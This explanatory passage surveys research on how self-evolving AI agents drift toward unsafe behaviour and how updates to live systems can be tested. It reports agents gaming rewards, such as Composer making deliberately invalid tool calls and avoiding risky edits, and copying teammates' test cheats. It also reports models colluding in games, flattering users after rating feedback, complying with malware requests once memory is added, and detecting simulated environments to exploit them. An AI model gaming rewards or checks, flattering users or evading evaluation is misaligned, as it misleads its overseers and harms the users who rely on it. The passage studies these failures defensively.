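The coding agent's weights did not change in the memory experiment. It worked through 50 real software repairs for three rounds and condensed what had worked into written strategies. The researchers then prepended those strategies to the 160 malicious requests. The agent refused 159 requests without the strategies and 87 with them, while successful attacks rose from 1 to 33. With the strategies, the other 40 answers were neither refusals nor successful attacks. The judge's scale has grades for irrelevant and incomplete code, so the fall in refusals overstates the rise in usable malware.

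Besides the notes, the two tests differed in their instructions. The original instructions described the model only as a helpful coding assistant. The new ones added that it could learn from earlier successes to help it complete the current task. This encouragement, or the longer prompt, might have caused some of the change.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents practise on harmless web tasks and save lessons with ReasoningBank (the memory method from the previous section), then gave them harmful requests in a browser. They also ran the missing control, in which they removed the lessons and lengthened the instructions by the same amount. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

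| Model | No lessons | With lessons | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Length therefore explains little of the effect. The same pattern appeared in simulated household tasks, and showing the agent more lessons at a time made it less safe. Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which a lesson had turned a safe response unsafe. Most lessons described how to get something done, such as opening a cupboard and placing an object inside, and none described when to stop. Reading several successful procedures seems to make an agent more inclined to carry out another.

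In the household tests, between 18% and 39% of these failures occurred because the lesson reminded the agent of the correct output format. Without that reminder, the agent had been harmless only because its commands were malformed. Evaluators should count these cases separately, since the agent was no more cautious before it learned the format.

### Ratings that teach an agent to please

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from its users' approval. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases about sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a job description, a record of past actions with their ratings, and a new request. In one customer-service case, the record listed a success rate of 99.5% for refunds and 2% for explaining the firm's policy, followed by six examples, three successful and three not. When a customer then asked, "What is your exchange policy?", the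 agent refunded the customer's latest order.

The medical cases were more alarming. In one, past users had rated reassuring responses highly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Claude Sonnet 4, given a similar record, told the user to go to an emergency room, explaining that safety had to come before satisfaction scores. The table gives the number of responses, out of ten in each field, that human judges found unsafe in one of three runs.

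| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance | Total of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 25 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 4 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

According to the paper, leading models, including GPT-5, misbehaved in more than 60% of cases. The average was that high, but GPT-5 misbehaved in about a third of cases. The automated judge's totals differed from the human totals by at most two cases per model, so its use is not a serious weakness here.

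No model gave an unsafe response when the memory was empty. In the refund example, the instructions still defined success as a rating of 90 or more, so the definition alone wasn't enough to cause the behaviour. But the researchers made up the ratings in these records, and few real firms would find that refunds please nearly everyone and explanations almost nobody. The 40 cases measure how a model responds to a badly skewed record, not how often an agent would end up with one.

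In a second experiment, the record built up from the agent's own interactions. Qwen2.5-72B played both a service agent and its customers for 100 rounds, and the researchers asked the agent ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its behavior was steady until round 60, then abruptly got worse. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began treating refunds as the way to earn ratings. This is better evidence of learning, but it comes from one history and a few questions. The simulated ratings could also have rewarded bad behavior. The rater instructions in the paper's appendix are for a drone sale, and under them only a seller who lies about what the drone can do gets a high score.

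Is skewed feedback necessary, or does an agent drift simply by storing its own answers? Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, tested nine models with memories that mixed sound and misleading advice. Each model answered three rounds of related questions and stored its answers after each round. In half of the tests, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and criticised caution. Averaged over the nine models, these were the percentages of unsafe answers:

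| Feedback | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 77.5 | 75.2 |
| Biased towards shortcuts | 76.2 | 84.2 | 85.5 |

The misleading memories made answers less safe from the start. In the first round, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 67.0% of questions with the memories, compared with 27.3% without any memory. But answers became no worse over the rounds unless the feedback rewarded unsafe answers. This is only partial evidence against the claim that agents become less safe as they learn from experience, because the test lasted just three rounds, and Zhao and colleagues saw safety decline over hundreds of steps without harmful tasks.

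The other half of the benchmark, which uses tools such as email, shows why the control without memory matters. Over three rounds, unsafe actions by Qwen3-32B rose from 77.1% to 89.2% with memory and from 78.3% to 89.2% without it, so the later tasks must have been harder to do safely. Without the control, the rise would have looked like drift.

### New tools and new workflows

To test how agents reuse tools they have written, Shao and colleagues gave them 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool and store it. The second made the same tool risky to use. For example, an agent might write a program that unpacks an archive, and then receive an archive built to overwrite a system file. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases, with rates from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. In about half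 of these failures, the stored tool was flawed. In the rest, the tool was sound, but the agent left out a check that the new situation required.

In one hand-made case, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, and later used it on medical records. The tool left in the patients' ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify someone.

These results don't establish that the agents became less safe, because the experiment had no comparison in which an agent wrote a fresh program for the second task. A model that writes insecure code for the first task may also do so when it starts fresh on the second. The instructions also offered unusual incentives, promising a reward for creating helpful tools and a million dollars for a correct solution.

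In another test, the researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular open-source projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The best of six models refused 7.28% of the 371 samples. But the agents were told to rely mainly on each project's description and to use the code only for reference. When the researchers added an instruction to refuse unsafe projects, the same model refused 69.0%, so it could often find the danger when it had a reason to look. The experiment also tests resistance to outside attackers more than it tests learning from experience.

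The workflow experiment used AFlow, a program that tries different arrangements of steps and keeps those that score well on programming exercises. After 20 rounds of search, the best arrangement asked the model for three separate answers and then chose one. The choosing step tended to select the most detailed answer. In one case, it selected a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message.

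A rough calculation suggests how this could remove so many refusals. The model originally refused 36.3% of requests. If three answers were independent and the last step always preferred code to a refusal, the workflow would refuse only when all three answers were refusals:

0.363³ ≈ 0.048, or 4.8%

The measured rate was 5.6%. Real answers to the same request aren't independent, so the close match may be partly luck. Still, the model need not have become more willing to write malware, because a workflow can make an agent less safe by giving the same model more chances to comply.

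### What reduced the damage

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each kind of change. The table gives the share of safe answers or refusals, so higher is better.

| Remedy | Before learning | After learning | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra safety training for a self-trained model | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Telling the coding agent that its memories are for reference only | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
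| The same reminder in the 40 rating cases | 100% | 28.2% | 48.6% |
| A safety instruction for the workflow's choosing step | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

All of the mitigations helped, but none restored the original level of safety. The reminder about memories didn't measurably reduce performance, since the coding agent still completed 60% of its repairs. The researchers propose scanning new tools for security problems before storing them and checking them again at each reuse, but they didn't test this.

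Xie and colleagues got better results by letting the agent correct its memory. They compared a safety instruction with a tool that rewrites misleading entries, which they combined with web search. These are the average percentages of unsafe answers in the third round of questions:

| Defence | No feedback | Biased feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 85.5 |
| Safety instruction | 54.5 | 69.6 |
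| Memory correction and web search | 35.4 | 49.9 |

Some of the improvement may come from looking up the right answer. The correction tool helped much less in the tasks that used email and similar programs, where there was no web search.

Another idea is to give the agent memories of refusing harmful tasks. Zhao and colleagues added experience from 50 harmful tasks to the harmless lessons. When this experience included refusals, it largely prevented the rise in unsafe actions, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks. When it consisted only of harmful tasks carried out successfully, safety fell further.

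*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a more selective approach called MemTX. It treats storing a memory and accepting it as true as separate steps, and records where each memory came from and what depends on it. If the refund lesson turned out to be wrong, the agent's owner could trace and correct whatever the agent had derived from it. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 publications and found less work of this kind, on governing or repairing information, than on storing and retrieving it.

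### Rewarded shortcuts in one agent and in a group

A single lucky refund changed the service agent's behaviour. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general account of such changes. In this account, training gives an agent a preference for following a rule. After release, the agent tries breaking the rule, gets a higher reward, and keeps the result in its history. Each success makes the next violation more likely, until the history outweighs the training. In a group, an agent can also learn from violations that brought other agents higher rewards.

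To test the effect on one agent, researchers gave models mathematics problems to solve with or without a coding tool. They deducted 0.7 points for using the tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. Because the tool carries an extra deduction of 0.5 points, using it on an easy problem is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 42 percentage points (0.5/1.2). On a hard problem, the threshold is 10 percentage points (0.5/5.0). Skipping the tool is usually sensible on easy problems, but there is a risk that models will carry the habit over to hard ones.

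The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-4B to use the tool appropriately, one with GRPO and one with DPO, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. They then tested both models on hard problems before and after five rounds of experience with easy ones.

| Model | Tool use on hard problems | Accuracy on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
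| With DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| With GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |

Both trained versions started ahead of the original model and finished slightly behind it. The drop in tool use can't explain all of this decline. In the first round, the DPO version's accuracy fell by 9.5 points while its tool use fell by only 0.6, so the growing history may have distracted the model in other ways. Also, an agent that skips a useful tool has become worse at its job but hasn't necessarily broken a safety rule.

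The group experiment comes closer to a violation. Eight copies of Qwen3-8B decided at the same time whether to collude, and after each of three rounds they saw what everyone had done. If enough agents colluded, each colluder's money grew by 20%. If too few did, each colluder lost 20%. Agents that stayed out kept what they had. An agent that expects collusion to succeed with probability p therefore gains by joining when

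1.2p + 0.8(1 − p) > 1, which means p > 0.5

When collusion needed four agents to succeed, the original model colluded 76.8% of the time. Training against collusion reduced this to 57.1% with DPO and 35.7% with GRPO, but the rates climbed again as agents saw collusion succeed. In one game between GRPO-trained agents, the number of colluders rose from five to seven and then to eight. When collusion needed six or eight agents, early attempts failed, and collusion had often almost disappeared by the third round. Experience reinforced whichever behaviour was more successful, including the safe one. These rates are rough, since seven scenarios with eight agents give only 56 decisions per round.

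Training held up better in a third test. Eight agents bargained over a number for six rounds, some assigned to push it up and the others to push it down. Han and colleagues counted any proposal that failed to move the number in the agent's assigned direction as a violation. Violations increased in GPT-4.1-mini and the original Qwen3-4B but stayed low in the DPO-trained version of Qwen3-4B. This count is strict, because even proposing no change, perhaps as a compromise, was a violation.

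### Copying a teammate's cheat

The agents in the collusion game were small, and the rewards openly favoured breaking the rule. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied newer models that were explicitly told not to cheat. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program always failed it. The agent could act honestly by submitting the correct program anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer the test expected.

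Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agent sessions, and fixed the design and main measure of each experiment in advance. About four-fifths of the sessions used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code that labeled each submission as accepted or rejected.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
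|---|---|
| An empty record | 6% |
| An empty record and a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

A cheat in the record can show an agent a method that works and suggest what the team permits. To separate these effects, Vaid showed agents the same code with different labels. Agents copied it much more often when it was marked as accepted, so permission affects whether they cheat. But many also copied it when it was marked as rejected. No honest program could pass, so the record still showed them the only way to succeed. Most real programming tasks have an honest solution, so agents would probably copy cheats less often on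 them.

The models also differed greatly. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 sessions where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so these results don't settle which company's models are safer.

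Most of the change in behaviour ended with the conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. However, a shared record can prolong the effect by showing the cheat to each new agent.

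Vaid placed one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating would spread. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

When some honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating in the networks reached 12% instead of 30%. In the smaller teams, the timing of the warning mattered. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record already marked as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and warning the team before that decision. An evaluator could test a firm's office assistants the same way, by giving them a shared log that contains a rule-breaking shortcut marked as approved,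 one marked as rejected, or no shortcut, and counting how often they break the rule in each case.

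## How should each update of a live system be checked?

An agent that learns from its users every day can produce new versions faster than people can examine them. A person or program has to decide whether each new version should replace the old one. Cursor, which makes the code-completion tool Tab, largely automated this decision for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming requests by reading files, running commands and editing code.

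### Cursor's five-hour loop

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the process.

1. Programmers work with the current checkpoint, and Cursor's software records how they respond to what it does.
2. Cursor turns billions of tokens (words and pieces of words) from these sessions into rewards.
3. A training program adjusts all the model's weights.
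4. The new checkpoint goes through several test suites.
5. If the tests show no significant regression, the checkpoint replaces the old one.

One round takes about five hours, which is fast enough for each update to learn from sessions with the model it is changing. Training on an older model's sessions would make a habit more likely to grow past the point where it helps. SpaceX has since bought the company and renamed its product Grok Build, according to *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026).

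One of the test suites is CursorBench, whose tasks come from the work of Cursor's engineers. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes typical requests as short and vague, with a median length of 390 characters, while the median solution changes 181 lines of code. Other tests cover ambiguous requests, interruptions, and questions the agent should answer without editing anything. They measure how useful and considerate the agent is more than how much harm it might do.

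Cursor also ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users. It reported these changes for Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the user's code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. Like Tab's acceptance rate, the first two measures mainly reflect what the training was meant to improve. Daily Dose of DS, an online course, gives kept edits and messages from dissatisfied users as examples of the reward signals. If nobody notices a security flaw in an edit, the edit stays in the user's code and counts as a success.

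### Two ways around the reward

The first reward hack involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer began to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples.

The second fault was harder to recognise because asking clarifying questions is often the right thing to do. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. The reward never made it better to stop asking and edit. Cursor's monitoring revealed the problem when the share of responses with edits was falling steeply, and the engineers changed the reward to stabilise that share.

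An A/B test might not catch an agent that avoids risky requests. In an invented example, 80 of every 100 requests are easy, and 95% of the edits for them last. The other 20 are risky, and half of the edits for them last. An agent that attempts everything makes 76 + 10 = 86 lasting edits, a rate of 86%. An agent that asks questions about the risky requests instead of attempting them makes 76 lasting edits out of 80, a rate of 95%. Measured quality rises by 9 points, although users get ten fewer useful edits. The evaluator has to track the number of edits as well as the share that last.

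### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training gives a model more ways to cheat but makes cheating harder to get away with. They say a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users are "less forgiving" because they want their work done. They also argue that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition, and each attempted hack reveals a flaw to fix.

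That condition is the weak point, because reward hacking happens when the reward fails to capture what users want. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward can fit people's recorded preferences well and still fail once a model is trained to increase it. Training moves the model towards responses unlike those in the records, and the reward may be wrong for these new responses.

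Cursor's two cases give the claim limited support. Both habits developed during live training, and the company found the second through its own monitoring. Cheating in a simulation is sometimes noticed too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes simulated tasks in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. Automated monitoring tools helped the engineers find such workarounds.

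Live use avoids one problem with simulations. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano says that the model can sometimes detect that its environment is simulated, and then tries tricks to get a better reward. Cursor makes its simulations as realistic as possible for this reason.

The claim is therefore reasonable for failures that users notice quickly and dislike. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of an edit, so they can report a program that crashes but not one that leaks customer data six months later. If they enjoy one of the agent's bad habits, they may not complain at all.

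### The update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. After the update, the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's checks did not stop the update before release.

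| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

OpenAI also ran safety tests that could block a release, but these mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. The company had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had research projects on related problems, but it had not turned any of this work into a release test. It gave the good test results more weight than the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

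OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account adds that the update introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment, so the cause is less certain than the fact that the checks failed. Whatever the cause, testers need to check the combined update, even if every part of it has already passed.

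The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B test results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

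OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so its experts could spend a long time testing each one. Cursor could not rely on the same kind of expert testing, because a new checkpoint every five hours adds up to 1,752 a year. Automatic tests therefore have to do most of the checking, and their value depends partly on how many trials they run.

### How many trials does one update need?

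Suppose the firm's new office assistant makes no unauthorised payments in 300 test requests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean result is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. If the assistant handles 10,000 such requests a month, it could still make up to 100 unauthorised payments a month. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 trials without a failure. The trials also have to resemble real requests and differ from one another. Asking the same 30 questions 100 times each shows only how the assistant handles those 30 questions.

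Comparing two versions takes more trials, because chance affects both results. To detect a difference between failure rates p₁ and p₂, each version needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The number 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (the test's power). For rates of 1% and 2%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 trials per version. For 0.1% and 0.2%, it gives about 23,500.

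Harder tests can reduce the number of trials needed. If the assistant fails 20% of a set of deliberately confusing payment requests, about 80 trials per version are enough to detect a rise to 40%. The boundary-state tests for game-playing agents have the same advantage. A harder test can quickly show that an update has made the assistant worse in difficult cases, though it can't measure how often the assistant will fail in ordinary use.

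With 20 trials, even a large regression will usually not be statistically significant, so a rule that releases any update without a significant regression favours developers who test little. The firm can instead use a non-inferiority test, which an update passes only if the results rule out a rise in the failure rate larger than a chosen margin. If the failure rate is 1% and the margin is one percentage point, the firm needs about 1,200 trials per version to have an 80% chance of approving a harmless update. With fewer trials, more harmless updates fail, but that is usually safer than releasing a harmful one.

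### What goes wrong over 1,750 updates

Testing each of 1,752 harmless updates at the 5% level gives about 88 false alarms a year. About half will be apparent rises in the failure rate and half apparent improvements, so a tester who blocks an update after every apparent rise will wrongly block about 44 updates a year.

Now suppose that 20 of the year's updates double the failure rate. With 80% power, the test detects 16 of them and misses four. The engineers see about 60 alarms, nearly three-quarters of them false, and may start to ignore the alarms.

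One remedy is to repeat the test on new trials and block an update only if the failure rate appears to rise both times. This reduces the 44 wrongly blocked updates to about one a year, but it catches only 64% of the harmful ones (0.8 × 0.8). Another is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of updates, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the year to about 5%. Each version then needs about 7,500 trials instead of 2,300 for the same power. The second remedy is better if trials are easy to run.

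Small losses can add up to a large decline even if every update passes a perfectly accurate test. Suppose the assistant handles 95% of requests correctly, and the firm lets each update lower that figure by up to 0.1 percentage points. After 50 updates, or about ten days at Cursor's pace, the assistant could be down to 90% without any update breaking the rule. No practical test would detect the individual losses, since showing that a failure rate of 1% has risen by no more than 0.1 points takes over 120,000 trials per version.

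The firm can prevent this by also comparing every version with a fixed reference, such as the checkpoint it released in January, and limiting the total loss to one point. Microsoft's November 2026 guide to updating agents on its Foundry platform uses the current version as the baseline and replaces that baseline after each release. The guide also sets a minimum quality score, which would limit a decline, but an agent that starts well above the minimum could still get much worse before reaching it.

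A fixed reference only works if both versions are run on the same tasks. Cursor regularly replaces CursorBench's tasks with harder ones to match what its users do. This keeps the test realistic, but a score from June can't be compared with one from December, so the tester has to keep the reference checkpoint in working order and run it on the new tasks too. Holding back some tasks for occasional use also helps, as Skye and Eam did with questions for their final test.

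### Looking at the results more than once

After an update goes live, results keep arriving, and engineers will want to stop as soon as something looks wrong. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% false-alarm rate only if they check the results once, at a sample size chosen in advance. If they check ten times at equal intervals and stop at the first significant result, the false-alarm rate rises to about 19%, and it approaches 100% as the number of checks grows.

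A sequential test allows any number of looks. Suppose long experience shows that the assistant fails 1% of the time, and the firm wants to know if an update has raised this to 2%. The test keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each trial, it multiplies the score by how much more likely the result would be at 2% than at 1%:

- After a failure, it multiplies by 0.02/0.01 = 2.
- After a success, it multiplies by 0.98/0.99 ≈ 0.99.

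If the true rate is still 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1, so the score does not grow on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the score ever reaches 20 to at most 1/20, or 5%, so the engineers can check it after every request and stop as soon as it reaches 20.

For example, with 3 failures in the first 100 requests, the score is about 3, and the test continues. With 8 failures in 200 requests, the score is about 36, so the test has already raised an alarm. The alarm takes about 800 requests on average if the true failure rate is 2%, and about 130 if it is 5%, so the test catches the worst updates soonest. These figures are lower than 2,300 mainly because the test compares the update with a known rate rather than with a second set of trials.

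This test works less well when the failure rate rises later, perhaps because the agent keeps learning or the firm's customers change. After 1,000 requests with 10 failures, the score has fallen to about 0.04, and it has to climb back from there before a later problem can trigger the alarm. A change-detection method called CUSUM solves this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it drops below 1.

The drawback is that a false alarm becomes certain in the long run, so the firm has to decide how often it can tolerate one. With an alarm threshold of 10,000, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 10,000 requests. At that threshold, a rise to 2% takes about 2,400 requests to detect, and a rise to 5% takes about 380.

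An alarm doesn't show what has changed. Microsoft's guide tells engineers to check first for failing tools, a new mix of requests, or a change in the program that grades the answers. It is also useful to compare the updated system with a fixed one, as Zhou and colleagues recommend for robots. The firm can do this by sending a small share of requests to the January checkpoint.

### Limited release and rollback

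Live trials expose real people to failures, a point also made in the interview about Composer. In a simulation, developers can let a model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and a bad attempt wastes only computing time. The model gets only one attempt at a user's request, and the user has to deal with the result. Cursor therefore trained Composer in simulation first and used live training to refine a model that was already good.

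A limited release, also called a canary release, gives the new version to a small share of users. Suppose the assistant handles 40,000 requests a day, and an update doubles its failure rate from 1% to 2%. A full release would cause 400 extra failures a day, while a release to 5% of users would cause 20. But those users make only 2,000 requests a day, or about 420 in five hours, so the firm would need more than a day to collect 2,300 trials. Unless it has far more traffic, it can't release every five hours and still detect a change of this size before each full release.

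A limited release that lasts five hours can't reveal harm that takes a week to appear, however many users take part. A release can also miss harm because the firm measures the wrong thing, which is a separate problem from the release's size or length. OpenAI's A/B test was a limited release, and more users would probably have made the company more certain that people liked the flattery.

If an update is harmful, the firm needs to roll back to an earlier version. Frequent updates make it harder to choose which version to restore. About two and a half days passed between the full release of the GPT-4o update and OpenAI's first correction. If OpenAI had been updating the model every five hours, it could have released a dozen more checkpoints by then, each trained partly on conversations with the faulty ones. The firm would have to find the last good checkpoint and keep conversations with later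 checkpoints out of future training.

Restoring the weights is not enough if the agent also changes its memory, tools or instructions. If the faulty version saved a note that refunds please customers, the restored model would still read that note. The firm needs a dated copy of everything the agent can change and a record of which version took each action. The firm would still have to correct the refunds already paid.

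The old version may also be unsuited to the current environment. If the delivery robot's latest update makes it brake against walls, the owner might restore the version from before the floor was polished, but that version slides into walls on the polished floor. The owner should test the fallback version under current conditions before releasing the update. If no earlier version is safe on the new floor, the robot needs another fallback, such as driving slowly or stopping until someone fixes it.

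### What regulators ask for

Regulators face the same problem when they approve a system that will change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices submit a plan for future changes when they apply for approval of a device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their expected effects. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without a new application for each. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) notes that this may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve over time. The FDA first issued the guidance as final in December 2024, and Yoo (2025) dates the current version to 18 August 2025.

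A plan for a program that looks for tumours in scans might allow monthly retraining if each new version misses no more than 2% of tumours in a sealed set of scans. By the statistics above, the set must include about 150 scans with tumours to put the 95% upper bound on the miss rate at 2%, even if the version misses none. The maker also has to commit to the limit before seeing the results, so it can't choose one to fit its latest version.

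The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. A substantial modification to such a system requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, a change to a system that keeps learning does not count as substantial if the provider planned it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Article 15 requires developers to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how each system performs throughout its lifetime.

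These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment in effect since 27 July 2026 postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers. A general coding assistant is neither a medical device nor on that list, so under either set of rules a company could update one every five hours without a change plan.

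## How can an evaluator tell good adaptation from unsafe drift?

With or without a change plan, an evaluator has to judge what an agent has learned, and the reward alone is not enough. A robot that makes 38 deliveries an hour by braking early gets the same reward as one that makes 38 by squeezing past people. A higher reward is not evidence of safe adaptation either, because the increase may come from squeezing past people.

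In this invented example, two delivery robots of the same design work on different floors of a building. The owner allows at most 5 near-collisions per 1,000 deliveries, where a near-collision means passing within 30 centimetres of a person at more than walking pace. The cleaners polish both floors, and both robots keep learning for a week. The table shows their results and those of some comparison robots. We assume for now that each figure comes from enough deliveries that chance hardly matters.

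| Robot and floor | Deliveries an hour | Near-collisions per 1,000 deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Both robots before the polish, dry tiles | 40 | 2 |
| Frozen copy of the original, slippery tiles | 24 | 6 |
| Robot A, slippery tiles | 34 | 2 |
| Robot B, slippery tiles | 38 | 11 |
| Robot A, back on dry tiles | 36 | 1 |
| Robot B, back on dry tiles | 42 | 9 |
| New robots trained only on slippery tiles | 39 | 12 |

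B would rank above A on reward alone. Both would pass AlphaTest's usual adaptation condition, which here requires 32 deliveries (80% of the original 40). Counting near-collisions reverses the ranking, because A is well within the limit and B has more than double the number allowed.

In an hour, A makes 34 deliveries and has 34 × 2/1,000 = 0.068 near-collisions, while B makes 38 deliveries and has 38 × 11/1,000 = 0.418. B therefore makes 4 more deliveries an hour and has 0.35 more near-collisions, or one extra near-collision for about every 11 extra deliveries. The owner has to decide whether B's speed makes up for the added risk. A reward of one point per delivery does not penalize near-collisions at all.

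Testing the robots on dry tiles again, with learning switched off, shows whether B's habit depends on the floor. Stopping is harder on polish, so some of the 11 near-collisions might have happened to any robot. But B still has 9 on dry tiles, where the original robot had 2, so it has kept the habit. A is now slower than dry tiles require, so the owner loses 4 deliveries an hour, but this doesn't endanger anyone.

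### What control agents add

The polish alone raised the frozen copy's near-collisions from 2 to 6. Learning then raised B's count to 11 and lowered A's back to 2. If the frozen copy had had 15 near-collisions after the polish, B's 11 would mean that learning had made it safer. B would still not be safe enough to pass, but the owner might give it more practice instead of undoing what it had learned.

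This comparison works only if the frozen copy drives in the same corridors at the same hours. Even then, the robots can affect each other's results. People who have jumped out of B's way may keep clear of every robot, which would lower the frozen copy's count and make B's learning look worse than it was.

The new robots start from random weights and train in a simulator with the same reward. They end with 12 near-collisions, which suggests that the reward favours close passing and that B's history is not the cause. A may not have discovered the faster method yet, so it could start passing closely too. If the new robots had ended with 2 near-collisions, the evaluator would look for the cause in B's earlier training.

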